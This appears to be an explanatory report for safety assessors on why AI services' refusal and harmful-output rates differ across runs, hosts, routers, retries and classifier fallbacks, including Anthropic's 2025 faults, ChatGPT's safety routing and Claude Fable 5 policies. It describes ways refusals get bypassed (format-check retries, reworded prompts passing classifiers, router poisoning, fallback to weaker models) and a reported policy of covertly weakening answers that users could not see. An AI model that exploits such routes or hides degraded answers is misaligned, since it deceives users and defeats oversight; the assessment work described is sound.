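| More models | 15 models; 127,224 records | 0.00% to 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model |
| Other requests in the batch | Five kinds of batch; 14,250 records | No overall effect, though the study could detect only changes of 4.7 percentage points or more |
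| Kernels | 55 cases in which the label had changed before | 22 changed again with standard kernels and none with batch-invariant ones |

Most of the apparent changes in the first study were scoring errors. One reviewer checked 63 of them by hand and found 17 real changes in behaviour. In many of the others, the model had reworded its refusal. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, or one in 600. The 15-model study relied on automatic scoring, so its higher rates may include many errors of the same kind.

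The changes had no consistent direction. Across the 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In the study of how other requests in the batch affect answers, 28 of 31 changes were towards the unsafe answer. That study confirmed a shared batch in only 22.1% of cases, so its finding of no overall effect is weak evidence.

Models whose text changed most under batching also had the most label changes, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable, because an automatic scorer can't change its label unless the text changes. But comparing texts is an easy first check because it doesn't require a judge.

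*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in unusual encodings, found more changes when it repeated greedy runs of the same model. Only 12% to 58% of responses were byte-identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal labels changed. Changes to and from refusal nearly cancelled out, so the gap the study measured moved by at most 0.010. Larsen's average flip rate at temperature 0 was even higher, but it counts any change over five runs.

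Results about accuracy don't transfer to refusals. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between runs. A model may give two answers to a hard test question nearly equal probability, yet be far more likely to refuse a malware request than to comply.

### When hosts run the same model differently

Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied such hosts from October to December 2025 through AI Ping, a service that routes requests among them. Of the 29 hosts the researchers counted, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Listed prices for popular models were mostly close to the developer's own, but hosts differed widely in speed, context limits (how much text the model can take in) and error handling. The share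 of slow responses was under 0.3% at some hosts and nearly 5% at others. The researchers belong to the team behind AI Ping, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of host matters.

The study did not measure refusals or harmful outputs, but two of its findings matter for measuring them. Some hosts sent a success code and an empty response when a request had failed. A classifier block can look the same, so a script could count a server failure as a refusal. Hosts also had different context limits. A host that cuts a long request to fit its limit may remove the system prompt or the passage that reveals a harmful purpose.

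Li and colleagues also note that a host could keep a model's name while quantizing or fine-tuning the model, adding a safety layer, transforming prompts, changing the default sampling settings or routing requests to a related model. They did not test how often hosts do this. An added safety layer would probably raise the refusal rate, perhaps for harmless requests too. The effect of a changed prompt is harder to predict. Chat models are trained on conversations in a particular format, called a template, and a host that uses the wrong one gives the model text unlike the examples in its safety training.

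There is better evidence that hosts can differ in the model's behaviour as well as in speed. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which some Kimi K2 hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version. But the comparison used coarse statistics on how the model called external tools, so it can't show whether refusals also differed between those hosts.

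Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and computing time. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the values each number can take from 65,536 to 16. Kadadekar reports that companion studies on the same equipment found much larger effects from quantization than from batching, and recommends that testers check quantization first. Kadadekar also cites earlier research showing that compression can change safety behaviour in ways that ordinary performance tests don't reveal. The quantized model therefore needs its own refusal test, even if the host reports good accuracy scores.

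Quantization also shows up differently from batching in a test, because it changes the weights once, while batching shifts the logits differently from run to run. Suppose a refusing token leads by 0.5 logits and quantization reduces that lead by 0.6, leaving the token 0.1 behind. Under greedy decoding, the model goes from always refusing to always complying, with a flip rate of 0% both before and after. At T = 1, its refusal rate falls from 62% to 48%. Repeated runs on that host would not reveal the cause, so the tester needs an unquantized copy for comparison.

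### The Anthropic faults of August 2025

Faults can also make a developer's own servers behave differently from one another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Models and dates | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | Routing fix from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
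| A wrong server setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should be rare | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Reversed on 2 September |
| A compiler fault made the sampler lose the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests, from late August | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. Two assessors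 testing Sonnet 4 on the same day could therefore have reached different types of server, depending on the platform and the conversation.

The second fault produced visible errors, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The third was harder to trace. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then give different tokens the highest probability, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. Engineers had added a workaround for temperature 0 in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the top-k tokens, and with certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong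 results.

A sampler that drops the most probable token could undermine even a firm refusal. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 95% and the sampler drops it, the response has to start with a different token, which might begin another refusal or a compliant answer. Anthropic described the incident as a loss of quality and published no refusal or harmful-output rates for it, so the effect on safety is unknown.

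Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its usual pre-release checks include safety evaluations and a trial on a small share of traffic. The evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since switched to an exact top-k method and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

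A safety evaluation can miss a fault of this size. Suppose a service has a harmful-output rate of 5%, and a tester sends 1,000 requests. If 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server, about eight of the tester's will. Even if all eight responses change from harmless to harmful, the rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of a 5% rate measured on 1,000 requests is about 0.7 points, so one such test could not reliably tell the fault from chance.

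### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Someone without access to the server can compare two endpoints (the addresses to which applications send requests) by sending both the same prompts many times and testing whether the answers follow the same distribution. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such methods from 2025. Gao and colleagues measure how similar the texts in two sets of answers are, character by character or token by token. Zhu and colleagues rank one answer from the endpoint against about 100 from a trusted local copy of the model, using the copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to fall at any rank.

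Gao's method needs only the model's answers, so an assessor could also use it on a closed model, for instance to compare the developer's API with a cloud host. It can show that the two differ, but not which one behaves as the developer intended.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a more sensitive test, Token-DiFR, for models whose weights the tester has. It uses a common way of sampling: the software adds a seeded random number g, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. A tester who knows the seed can recreate those numbers. The tester then feeds the prompt and the host's answer through a trusted copy of the model and, at each position, calculates

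δ = (z_v + T·g_v) − (z_h + T·g_h)

where v is the token the trusted copy would pick and h is the token the host returned. If the tokens match, δ is 0. Rounding should produce only occasional small gaps, while an altered model produces more or larger ones. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the model correctly. At temperature 0 the random numbers drop out, so the test also works on hosts that don't accept a seed.

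The researchers tested three open-weight models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens per configuration. The method distinguished 4-bit quantization from correct serving almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Reduced precision in the model's cache, its stored record of earlier tokens, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the comparison included several kinds of hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect that the largest model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough.

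A tester also has to decide how much difference to accept. For the largest model, one correct but different serving program deviated from the reference about as much as the reduced-precision cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main comparison, but another tester might reasonably count its deviation as normal variation.

None of these tests measures safety. A host can fail because of a numerical difference that never changes a refusal, or pass on ordinary prompts while using a safety classifier that reacts only to risky ones. Karvonen and colleagues used general chat prompts, so an assessor interested in refusals should also test borderline requests and compare the refusal rates.

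The tests can also miss faults that affect few requests. If 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server, a tester who sends 50 independent requests has about a one-in-three chance of reaching it at least once. An endpoint may pass one day and change the next, so the tester has to repeat the check for as long as the safety result is in use.

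## Working out which model answers a risky request

Even if a host runs every model correctly, a refusal rate measured on one model applies only to the requests that the router sends to that model. Assessors therefore need to know which models receive risky requests. This depends partly on whether the developer built the router to save money or to reduce harm.

### How a cost router decides

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, describe how routers trade quality against cost. For each candidate model, the router estimates the quality of the answer, Q, and the cost of producing it, C. It then picks the model with the highest value of

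(1 − λ)Q − λC

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. At λ = 0 the router picks the model with the best expected answer, and at λ = 1 it picks the cheapest. The formula has no term for harm. Harm affects the choice only if the quality ratings used in training penalise harmful answers.

Those ratings often come from people's preferences. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) describes RouteLLM, a family of open-source routers that choose between a strong model and a weak one. RouteLLM's developers trained the routers on 120,000 synthetic examples and 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The routers learned to predict the probability that the strong model's answer would win. If that probability is above a threshold, the request goes to the strong model.

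Most routers use only the current message to choose a model. In WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, 41% of conversations have more than one turn, and a short follow-up often makes little sense alone. Xue and colleagues give the example of "what should I eat?" after a discussion of COVID symptoms. Similarly, "How long does it take to work?" looks like an easy question for a cheap model, even if the previous ten messages were about poisons. The cheap model then has to detect the danger from those earlier messages, which the router did not use.

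Xue and colleagues' own router takes earlier turns into account and tracks how much of the conversation each model has already processed. Some developers charge less for text that a model has in its cache. In one price list they cite, new input to Claude Sonnet costs $3.00 per million tokens and cached input $0.30. If Sonnet has already processed 9,000 tokens of a 10,000-token conversation, the input for its next answer costs 0.57 cents. A model that charges $1.00 per million tokens but has nothing cached would cost 1 cent, so price favors staying with Sonnet.

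With such a router, the model that answers a risky question can depend on which model answered earlier questions in the conversation. A tester who sends each request in a new conversation may reach a different model from a user who asks the same thing at the end of a long chat.

### How a safety router decides

A safety router can work in two ways. It can detect a sensitive message and send it to a model the developer has chosen for such messages, as ChatGPT's does. Or it can predict how likely each model is to give a harmful answer and pick the model with the lowest risk.

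In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) built routers of the second type from data on which models had given harmful answers to which requests. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical method, which in the basic version predicts harm from the words and word pairs in the request. The router chooses once, based only on the request, before the model starts work. Its choice therefore can't take account of malicious instructions on a web page that an agent opens later.

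The wording of a request can influence both cost routers and safety routers.

### From traffic shares to a harmful-output rate

The harmful-output rate of a service with several models is a weighted average:

H = Σ_m s_m × h_m

Here s_m is the share of the harmful requests that the router sends to model m, and h_m is that model's harmful-output rate on those requests. The shares have to be measured on the harmful requests. A bill or usage report gives shares of all traffic, which can be very different.

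| Model | Share of all traffic | Share of harmful requests | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Strong | 90% | 20% | 2% |

Weighting each model's rate by its share of all traffic gives the service an apparent rate of 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.8%. Its actual rate on harmful requests is 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 2% = 16.4%, more than four times as high. An assessor who tested only the strong model, because it handles 90% of traffic, would report 2%.

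The 16.4% estimate relies on each model having the same rate of harmful answers on the requests it receives as on the whole set, which may not be true when a router chooses the requests. For example, out of 100 harmful requests, the weak model might always answer 20 harmfully and the strong model 2. If the router sends the weak model the 80 requests it handles safely, the service's rate could be 0%. If it sends the weak model 80 requests that include all 20 of its failures, and the strong model receives both of its own, the rate is 22%. The safest approach is to send the requests through the router, judge the answers, and record which model produced each one.

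The share of harmful requests that each model answers can also change while the models stay the same. A usage limit may move people to a smaller model, a classifier block may trigger a fallback to another model, and a fault like Anthropic's in August 2025 can send requests to the wrong servers. In the example, each 10 percentage points of harmful requests moved from the strong model to the weak one adds 1.8 percentage points to the service's rate.

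### Where harmful requests went in a 2025 test

In April 2025, Kassem and colleagues measured what share of 50 harmful AdvBench requests three RouteLLM routers sent to GPT-4o, the strong model, and to Mistral 7B Instruct, the weak one. Mistral gave harmful answers to all the requests and GPT-4o to none, so under the mixture formula the service's rate of harmful answers equals the share of requests sent to Mistral.

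| Router | Share sent to GPT-4o | Harmful-output rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | 96% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 92% |
| Language-model classifier | 48% | 52% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

Two of the trained routers did much worse than choosing between the two models at random, and the third did about as well. This pair of models makes the effect of routing look as large as possible, since one always failed and the other, GPT-4o, never did. When the harmful requests included persuasive arguments, GPT-4o failed on 60% of them, so sending it more requests would have helped less.

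Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock. The Anthropic router chose between Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and sent 10% of the harmful requests to Sonnet. The Meta router chose between Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and sent 69.3% to the larger one. The 69.3% figure can't come from a single pass over 50 requests, so it is unclear how many requests it covers. The study gives no harmful-output rates for these four models. If Haiku refused the requests as reliably as Sonnet, the Anthropic router's choice would not have affected safety.

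The study doesn't establish why the open-source routers sent harmful requests to the weak model. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of 48 such requests closely resembled examples in the training data, and suggested that someone could exploit this by planting examples. But they write that the training examples similar to AdvBench mostly favoured the strong model, which would predict the opposite result. Another possible explanation is that people who ask for something harmful prefer the model that supplies it. A strong model that refuses would then lose the comparison, and the router would learn to avoid it for such requests. They did not test this explanation.

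The routers' choices depended more on a request's subject than on its difficulty. The routers sent nearly all simple coding and arithmetic questions to GPT-4o, although the weak model could answer them equally well. A request for malware might therefore go to a different model from a request for a fraudulent letter, so assessors should calculate the share of requests each model answers separately for each type of harm.

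The router's threshold also affects which model answers a request. On a set of mathematics questions, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced the share sent to the strong model from 100% to 0%. The study didn't repeat this with harmful requests, but a builder who changes the threshold to save money should measure again what share of risky requests goes to each model.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results shouldn't be taken as estimates for current routers. Newer measurements that an assessor could reuse are hard to find. In October 2026, Bhatti and Vaddina listed this study among the three evaluations of safety routing they found, and none of the three publishes results for individual requests.

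### ChatGPT's safety routing

A few weeks after launching its GPT-5 router, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

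The model that answers these messages has changed since then.

| Date | Change | Model for sensitive messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces the plan | A reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking |
| Late September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that it is testing the system | A reasoning model, or a GPT-5 model designed for such topics |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 Instant, its fast model | GPT-5 Instant, if the user has selected Auto or a non-reasoning model |
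| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-5 Instant, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Not stated |

The October change, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, moved sensitive messages from slower models to a faster one, the updated GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI wrote that it handled these messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. Anyone who had assessed ChatGPT's handling of distress in September by testing GPT-5 Thinking would have had to repeat the assessment on GPT-5 Instant a few weeks later.

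#### Users' objections

Many users first noticed the routing when their conversations with GPT-4o changed. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify people when it switched models, and that some users found this patronising. One user's tests suggested that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered a switch, as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. The routing also raises a question of consent, because it overrode the user's choice of model.

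Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that the system routes each message separately, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will say which model is active when asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than the acute distress in the original announcement. He didn't mention a way to opt out.

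Asking ChatGPT which model is active doesn't reliably identify the model that wrote an earlier answer, because the question is a new message and the router may send it to a different model.

Some unnecessary switches are hard to avoid because the conversations that OpenAI wants to catch are rare. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and acknowledges that its detection has to accept some false positives. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so roughly 92% of the rerouted messages would be false positives. OpenAI has not given the real error rates in these announcements.

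#### What the October figures measure

OpenAI reported large improvements in October 2025. It compared the new system with the 15 August GPT-5 model on real traffic and in automated tests, while clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o.

| Topic | Fall in undesired answers in real traffic | Desired answers in automated tests | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
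|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the automated tests, so the 92% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings, so they often disagreed about what counts as undesired.

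The figures mainly measure the updated model, and none compares ChatGPT with routing on and off. The figure for self-harm in real traffic also reflects other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the time, so routing may have contributed to it. The updated model also differed outside these topics. In the system card addendum, OpenAI reports that the model's score for avoiding disallowed content rose from 0.720 to 0.800 on non-violent illegal activity but fell from 0.933 to 0.925 on extremism.

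Routing probably mattered most to people who had selected an older model such as GPT-4o, because people using the default would often have reached GPT-5 Instant anyway. For GPT-4o users, the benefit depended on how many sensitive messages the router detected. If it caught 80% of self-harm conversations and left the rest with GPT-4o, and the 52% improvement found by clinicians applied to the rerouted ones, undesired answers would fall by about 42% (0.80 × 52%).

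#### How it works now

The last entry about safety routing in OpenAI's release notes is dated 3 October 2025. The notes up to August 2026 don't mention a withdrawal of the system or a new destination model, so it is unclear from them how ChatGPT routes signs of distress today. A newer Instant model may have taken over the role, as happened with ordinary conversations when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026 and existing GPT-5.1 Instant conversations moved automatically to GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI has not confirmed in the notes that safety routing changed in the same way.

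Other kinds of routing have continued. Since March 2026, ChatGPT has switched paid users to GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and business customers can make the smaller model the default for automatic routing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* describe a different safeguard for GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September 2026. If monitoring suggests that an agent may have misunderstood its instructions, ChatGPT can pause or stop the conversation for the user to review.

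The user's age can also affect the answer. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a more protected version of ChatGPT for users OpenAI identifies as under 18 or whose age it cannot estimate confidently. So a test from a verified adult's account may not show what a teenager would receive.

An assessor of ChatGPT should ask OpenAI for the current routing rule and its date, because the 2025 announcements are evidence only of how the system worked then. Testing a single model chosen from the menu cannot show which model receives a distressed person's message.

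### Whether safety routing beats one well-chosen model

A company with several models could use the safest one for every request. Bhatti and Vaddina compared this option with safety routing, using published results from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. The data covered 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. An answer counted as harmful if either of two judge models labelled it so.

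The researchers formed random pools of two, three and five models, and one pool of all 44. They trained the router on some categories of request and tested it on others, because a safety router has to handle kinds of request that its developers didn't anticipate. They compared the router with always using the model that did best on the test requests, and with always using the model that did best on the training requests.

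| Models in the pool | Best model chosen with hindsight | Model chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router's harmful-output rate was 3.6 to 8.2 percentage points higher than that of the model chosen with hindsight, but 0.7 to 3.1 points lower than that of the model chosen on training data. Only the second comparison is useful for a real decision, because nobody can choose a model using the results of future requests. The hindsight choice had an unrealistic rate of 0.0% because Bhatti and Vaddina picked the best model separately for each group of test requests, and with 44 to choose from, one always happened to have no failures. Across all 393 requests, the safest single model had a rate of 3.3%.

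The router's small advantage came mostly from choosing a different fixed model. In 82% to 91% of the comparisons, the router sent every test request to the model that did best on the training data, and the median difference between the router and that model was zero. Picking one model for all requests by average predicted harm accounted for 98.2% of the router's average gain in the two-model pools and all of it in the larger ones.

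In a similar set of two-model pools, a router that always picked the model that would answer safely would have reduced harm by about 8 points compared with the model chosen on training data. The real router reduced it by 0.7 points. On unfamiliar categories, the wording of a request gave the router too little information about which model would fail.

The router did much better when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests. It beat even the model chosen with hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 points on average. It could learn, for example, that one model is weak on one category and send those requests elsewhere. Safety routing is therefore more promising for a service with a stable, well-understood mix of requests than for one facing new kinds of misuse.

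#### How far the result applies

The size of the effect depends heavily on the copyright requests, which made up 100 of the 393 and also produced much of the instability in Larsen's study. The loss from choosing a fixed model without hindsight was 4.1 points larger on unfamiliar categories than on familiar ones, but only 1.1 points larger once Bhatti and Vaddina removed the copyright requests.

The size of the gap also depends on the judge. With all 44 models and unfamiliar categories, the gap between the two fixed choices was 11.3 points when an answer counted as harmful if either judge labelled it so, but 1.2 points with the GPT judge alone. The safest model also differed between the two judges. Only three of the study's seven safety test sets met the criterion the researchers had set in advance for showing that unfamiliar categories widened the gap, and the effect was large only on the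 one discussed here.

Routing could also do little to reduce harm in AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents encounter malicious instructions while using tools. Choosing the best model for each task before it began would have reduced harm by at most two points, even with perfect knowledge of the outcomes, because one model already had a harm rate of 0.2%. This result doesn't show how much routing could help a group of agents with different weaknesses.

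Using one model for everything can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. The model with the lowest harm among the 44 refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A comparison based only on harmful requests would not show this, so an assessor should also send the same harmless requests to the router and the fixed model and compare their refusal rates.

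## Tracing what happens after a refusal, a block or an error

A router chooses a model before the first attempt. If that attempt fails, the service may try again, and the user may see only the final answer. A refusal rate that counts only first attempts can therefore be higher than the rate users experience.

### What triggers a retry and what changes

Four kinds of failure can lead to a retry: a server error or rate limit (a cap on how many requests an account may send), an answer in the wrong format, a classifier block, and a refusal by the model itself. The next attempt may repeat the same request, add to or edit the conversation, or go to another model.

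| Trigger | Same request, same model | Changed conversation | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error or rate limit | Same chance of refusal as before | A shortened conversation may lose the passage that reveals the risk | The backup model's refusal rate applies, mostly at busy times |
| Wrong format | Refusals written as prose may fail the check, so retries favour compliance | A correction such as "reply only in the required format" may press the model to answer | The backup model may be more willing to answer |
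| Classifier block | Often another block, but sometimes an answer | New wording may pass, whether or not the aim has changed | The second model's training and classifiers apply |
| Model's own refusal | A borderline request may now get an answer | Pushback may make an answer more or less likely | A more willing model may answer |

A retry after a server error usually matters least. If an overloaded server fails before the model writes anything, the next attempt is as likely to end in a refusal as the first was. A retry changes the overall refusal rate only if refusals are more likely than other answers to trigger it, or if the second attempt differs from the first.

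A format check can make refusals more likely to trigger a retry. Suppose an application needs answers in JSON, a structured data format, and the model refuses a borderline request in 60% of attempts, each time in ordinary prose. The application can't parse the prose, so it treats the refusal as a formatting error and tries again. With one retry, the chance of getting an answer rises from 40% to 64%, even though the developer didn't intend to bypass refusals.

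Some retries also change a setting. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, tested language models as robot controllers and limited the tokens each could write per turn. If a model reached the limit without issuing a command, the test software repeated the turn with twice the limit, up to 64,000 tokens. Alt left out any run that was still cut off. If models reason longest about hazardous situations, excluding such runs could remove some of the most relevant cases.

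### Anthropic's refusal and fallback mechanism

According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, a classifier block on the API stands as a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback.

Server-side fallback reruns a blocked request on another Claude model. By default, Anthropic selects that model based on the category of the block. A builder can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order. Each must be on Anthropic's list of permitted fallbacks for the requested model.

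Some categories have no recommended fallback. If a classifier blocks an attempt to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, the default mode returns the refusal, and Anthropic advises the builder to change the prompt. A harmless prompt can trigger this block, for example by asking the model to fill in a form with a field called "reasoning".

Only a classifier block starts the fallback. If the requested model is overloaded or its server fails, the API returns the error to the builder. If the *fallback* model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal with a suggested model to try directly. A request that would get an answer at a quiet time can therefore be refused at a busy one, even with the same models and classifiers.

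#### Blocks partway through an answer

When a classifier blocks an answer that the model has begun writing, the next step depends on whether the application streams its answers:

- In streaming mode, the partial text stays in the response and the fallback model continues from it. The fallback model receives only the text, without the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls.
- In non-streaming mode, the API leaves out the partial text and the fallback model starts afresh.

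A model may be less likely to refuse when it continues a partly written answer than when it starts from the request alone, because that answer already begins to comply. Builders normally can't make Claude Opus 4.8 continue a half-written answer, but *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide that Anthropic published at Fable 5's launch, describes an exception for answers that a classifier has interrupted. Neither document gives refusal rates for the two modes, so assessors should test the one their application uses.

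#### Later turns in the conversation

After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as they still have fallback turned on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids an attempt that a classifier would probably block again, since the earlier request is still part of the conversation. During that time, the weaker fallback model answers harmless follow-ups too, and its safeguards apply to riskier ones instead of the original model's.

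Sticky routing is easy to miss in a log. The response contains a marker where one model hands over to another, but a later turn that goes directly to the fallback model has no marker. To identify such a turn, the builder has to check the name of the served model or the record of attempts.

This routing can also affect repeated tests. The API identifies a conversation by a fingerprint of its earlier text and applies the routing across the builder's whole organisation. A tester who replays the same saved conversation within the hour may therefore reach the fallback model directly, and those runs would not be independent tests of the requested model. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so the API may try the requested model again at any time.

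#### Requests that bypass the fallback

A developer has to turn on fallback for each request. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as a "regenerate" button often build their own requests and may omit the setting. A user could then receive an answer from Opus 4.8, press the button for a better one and get a refusal.

The same problem arises when an agent starts other agents to handle parts of a task. The setting doesn't carry over to the new agents' requests. When a classifier blocks one agent, only that agent moves to the fallback model, so a single task can combine work from two models with different safeguards.

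Anthropic also charges builders for some requests that a classifier blocks before any output, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. The charge applies to three categories: biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction. Anthropic says these categories produce few false positives and that the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. Cyber requests blocked at that stage are free but count towards the rate limit.

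### One request through the app, the API and a batch

Suppose someone asks Claude Opus 5.5 for help with a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, and the cyber classifier blocks the request before the model produces any output. What happens next depends on how the request reached the model.

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Claude app, default settings | Opus 4.8 answers, and the app displays a notice |
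| Claude app, automatic switching off | The conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model |
| API, no fallback | The builder receives a refusal |
| API, default fallback | The model Anthropic recommends for cyber requests answers |
| API, default fallback, fallback model overloaded | The builder receives a refusal and the name of a model to try |
| Batch, no fallback | The item's status is "succeeded", but its content is a refusal |
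| Batch, fallback setting included | The item returns an error |

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* (October 2026), the app keeps a conversation on the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back. The classifiers also check files, web search results and the app's stored memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch.

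A batch is a group of requests that a builder submits together for later processing. Batches suit large safety tests, but they don't support server-side fallback. A tester who sends this request in a batch would correctly record a refusal, but someone using the app would get an answer from Opus 4.8, so the batch result doesn't show how the app behaves.

Builders can also retry from their own software. Anthropic supplies a component that works on any platform and sends blocked requests to a list of models in order. It keeps the rest of the conversation on the model that accepted the request, so it behaves much like server-side fallback. Builders using Claude Haiku 5.5, which has classifiers but no server-side fallback, need this component or their own retry rule.

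### Why Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model

Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and each type of harm according to what the model can do. A request that is too risky for a very capable model may be acceptable for a weaker one, because the weaker model's answer would help an attacker less. Legitimate users still get an answer from the weaker model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it argued that a reply from Opus 4.8 was "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

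Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research tasks, so Opus 5 has no biology fallback and uses safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so its classifiers send some requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. If one person asks Opus 5 a question and another asks Opus 5.5 the same question, Opus 5 may therefore answer both.

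The harmful-output rate, a common safety metric, doesn't measure how much each harmful answer would help an attacker. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 harmful requests to a strong model, and a weaker fallback model answers 10 of them harmfully. The fallback raises the rate for these requests from 0% to 10%, but the ten answers may be much less useful to an attacker than the strong model's would have been. The fallback can be riskier than an outright refusal and safer than an answer from the strong model, so an assessor needs to compare it with both.

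The main objection to default fallbacks is that they make the service harder to predict and audit. Anthropic doesn't publish the default fallback for each model, and its recommendations can change even if the builder's code doesn't. A builder can avoid this by naming a fallback model, but then has to keep the choice up to date.

The audit problem is less serious for builders than for outside researchers. Builders get an API response that lists every attempt, while outside researchers may attribute an answer from Opus 4.8 to the model named on the product's label.

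### What Anthropic disclosed when it launched Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced at Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026 that classifiers would send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to Opus 4.8. Distillation here means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. Anthropic wrote that users "will be informed whenever this occurs" and that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback.

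A fourth safeguard covered frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. The launch announcement did not list it among the classifier areas, but the model's 319-page system card described it in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on these requests rather than send them to another model. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the card stated that users would not see this happening. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

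Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but users could not tell when it applied to them. Safety testers would also have found it hard to detect a deliberately weakened answer, because it would have looked like an ordinary answer from the requested model, without a refusal or change of model to record.

#### The criticism and the reversal

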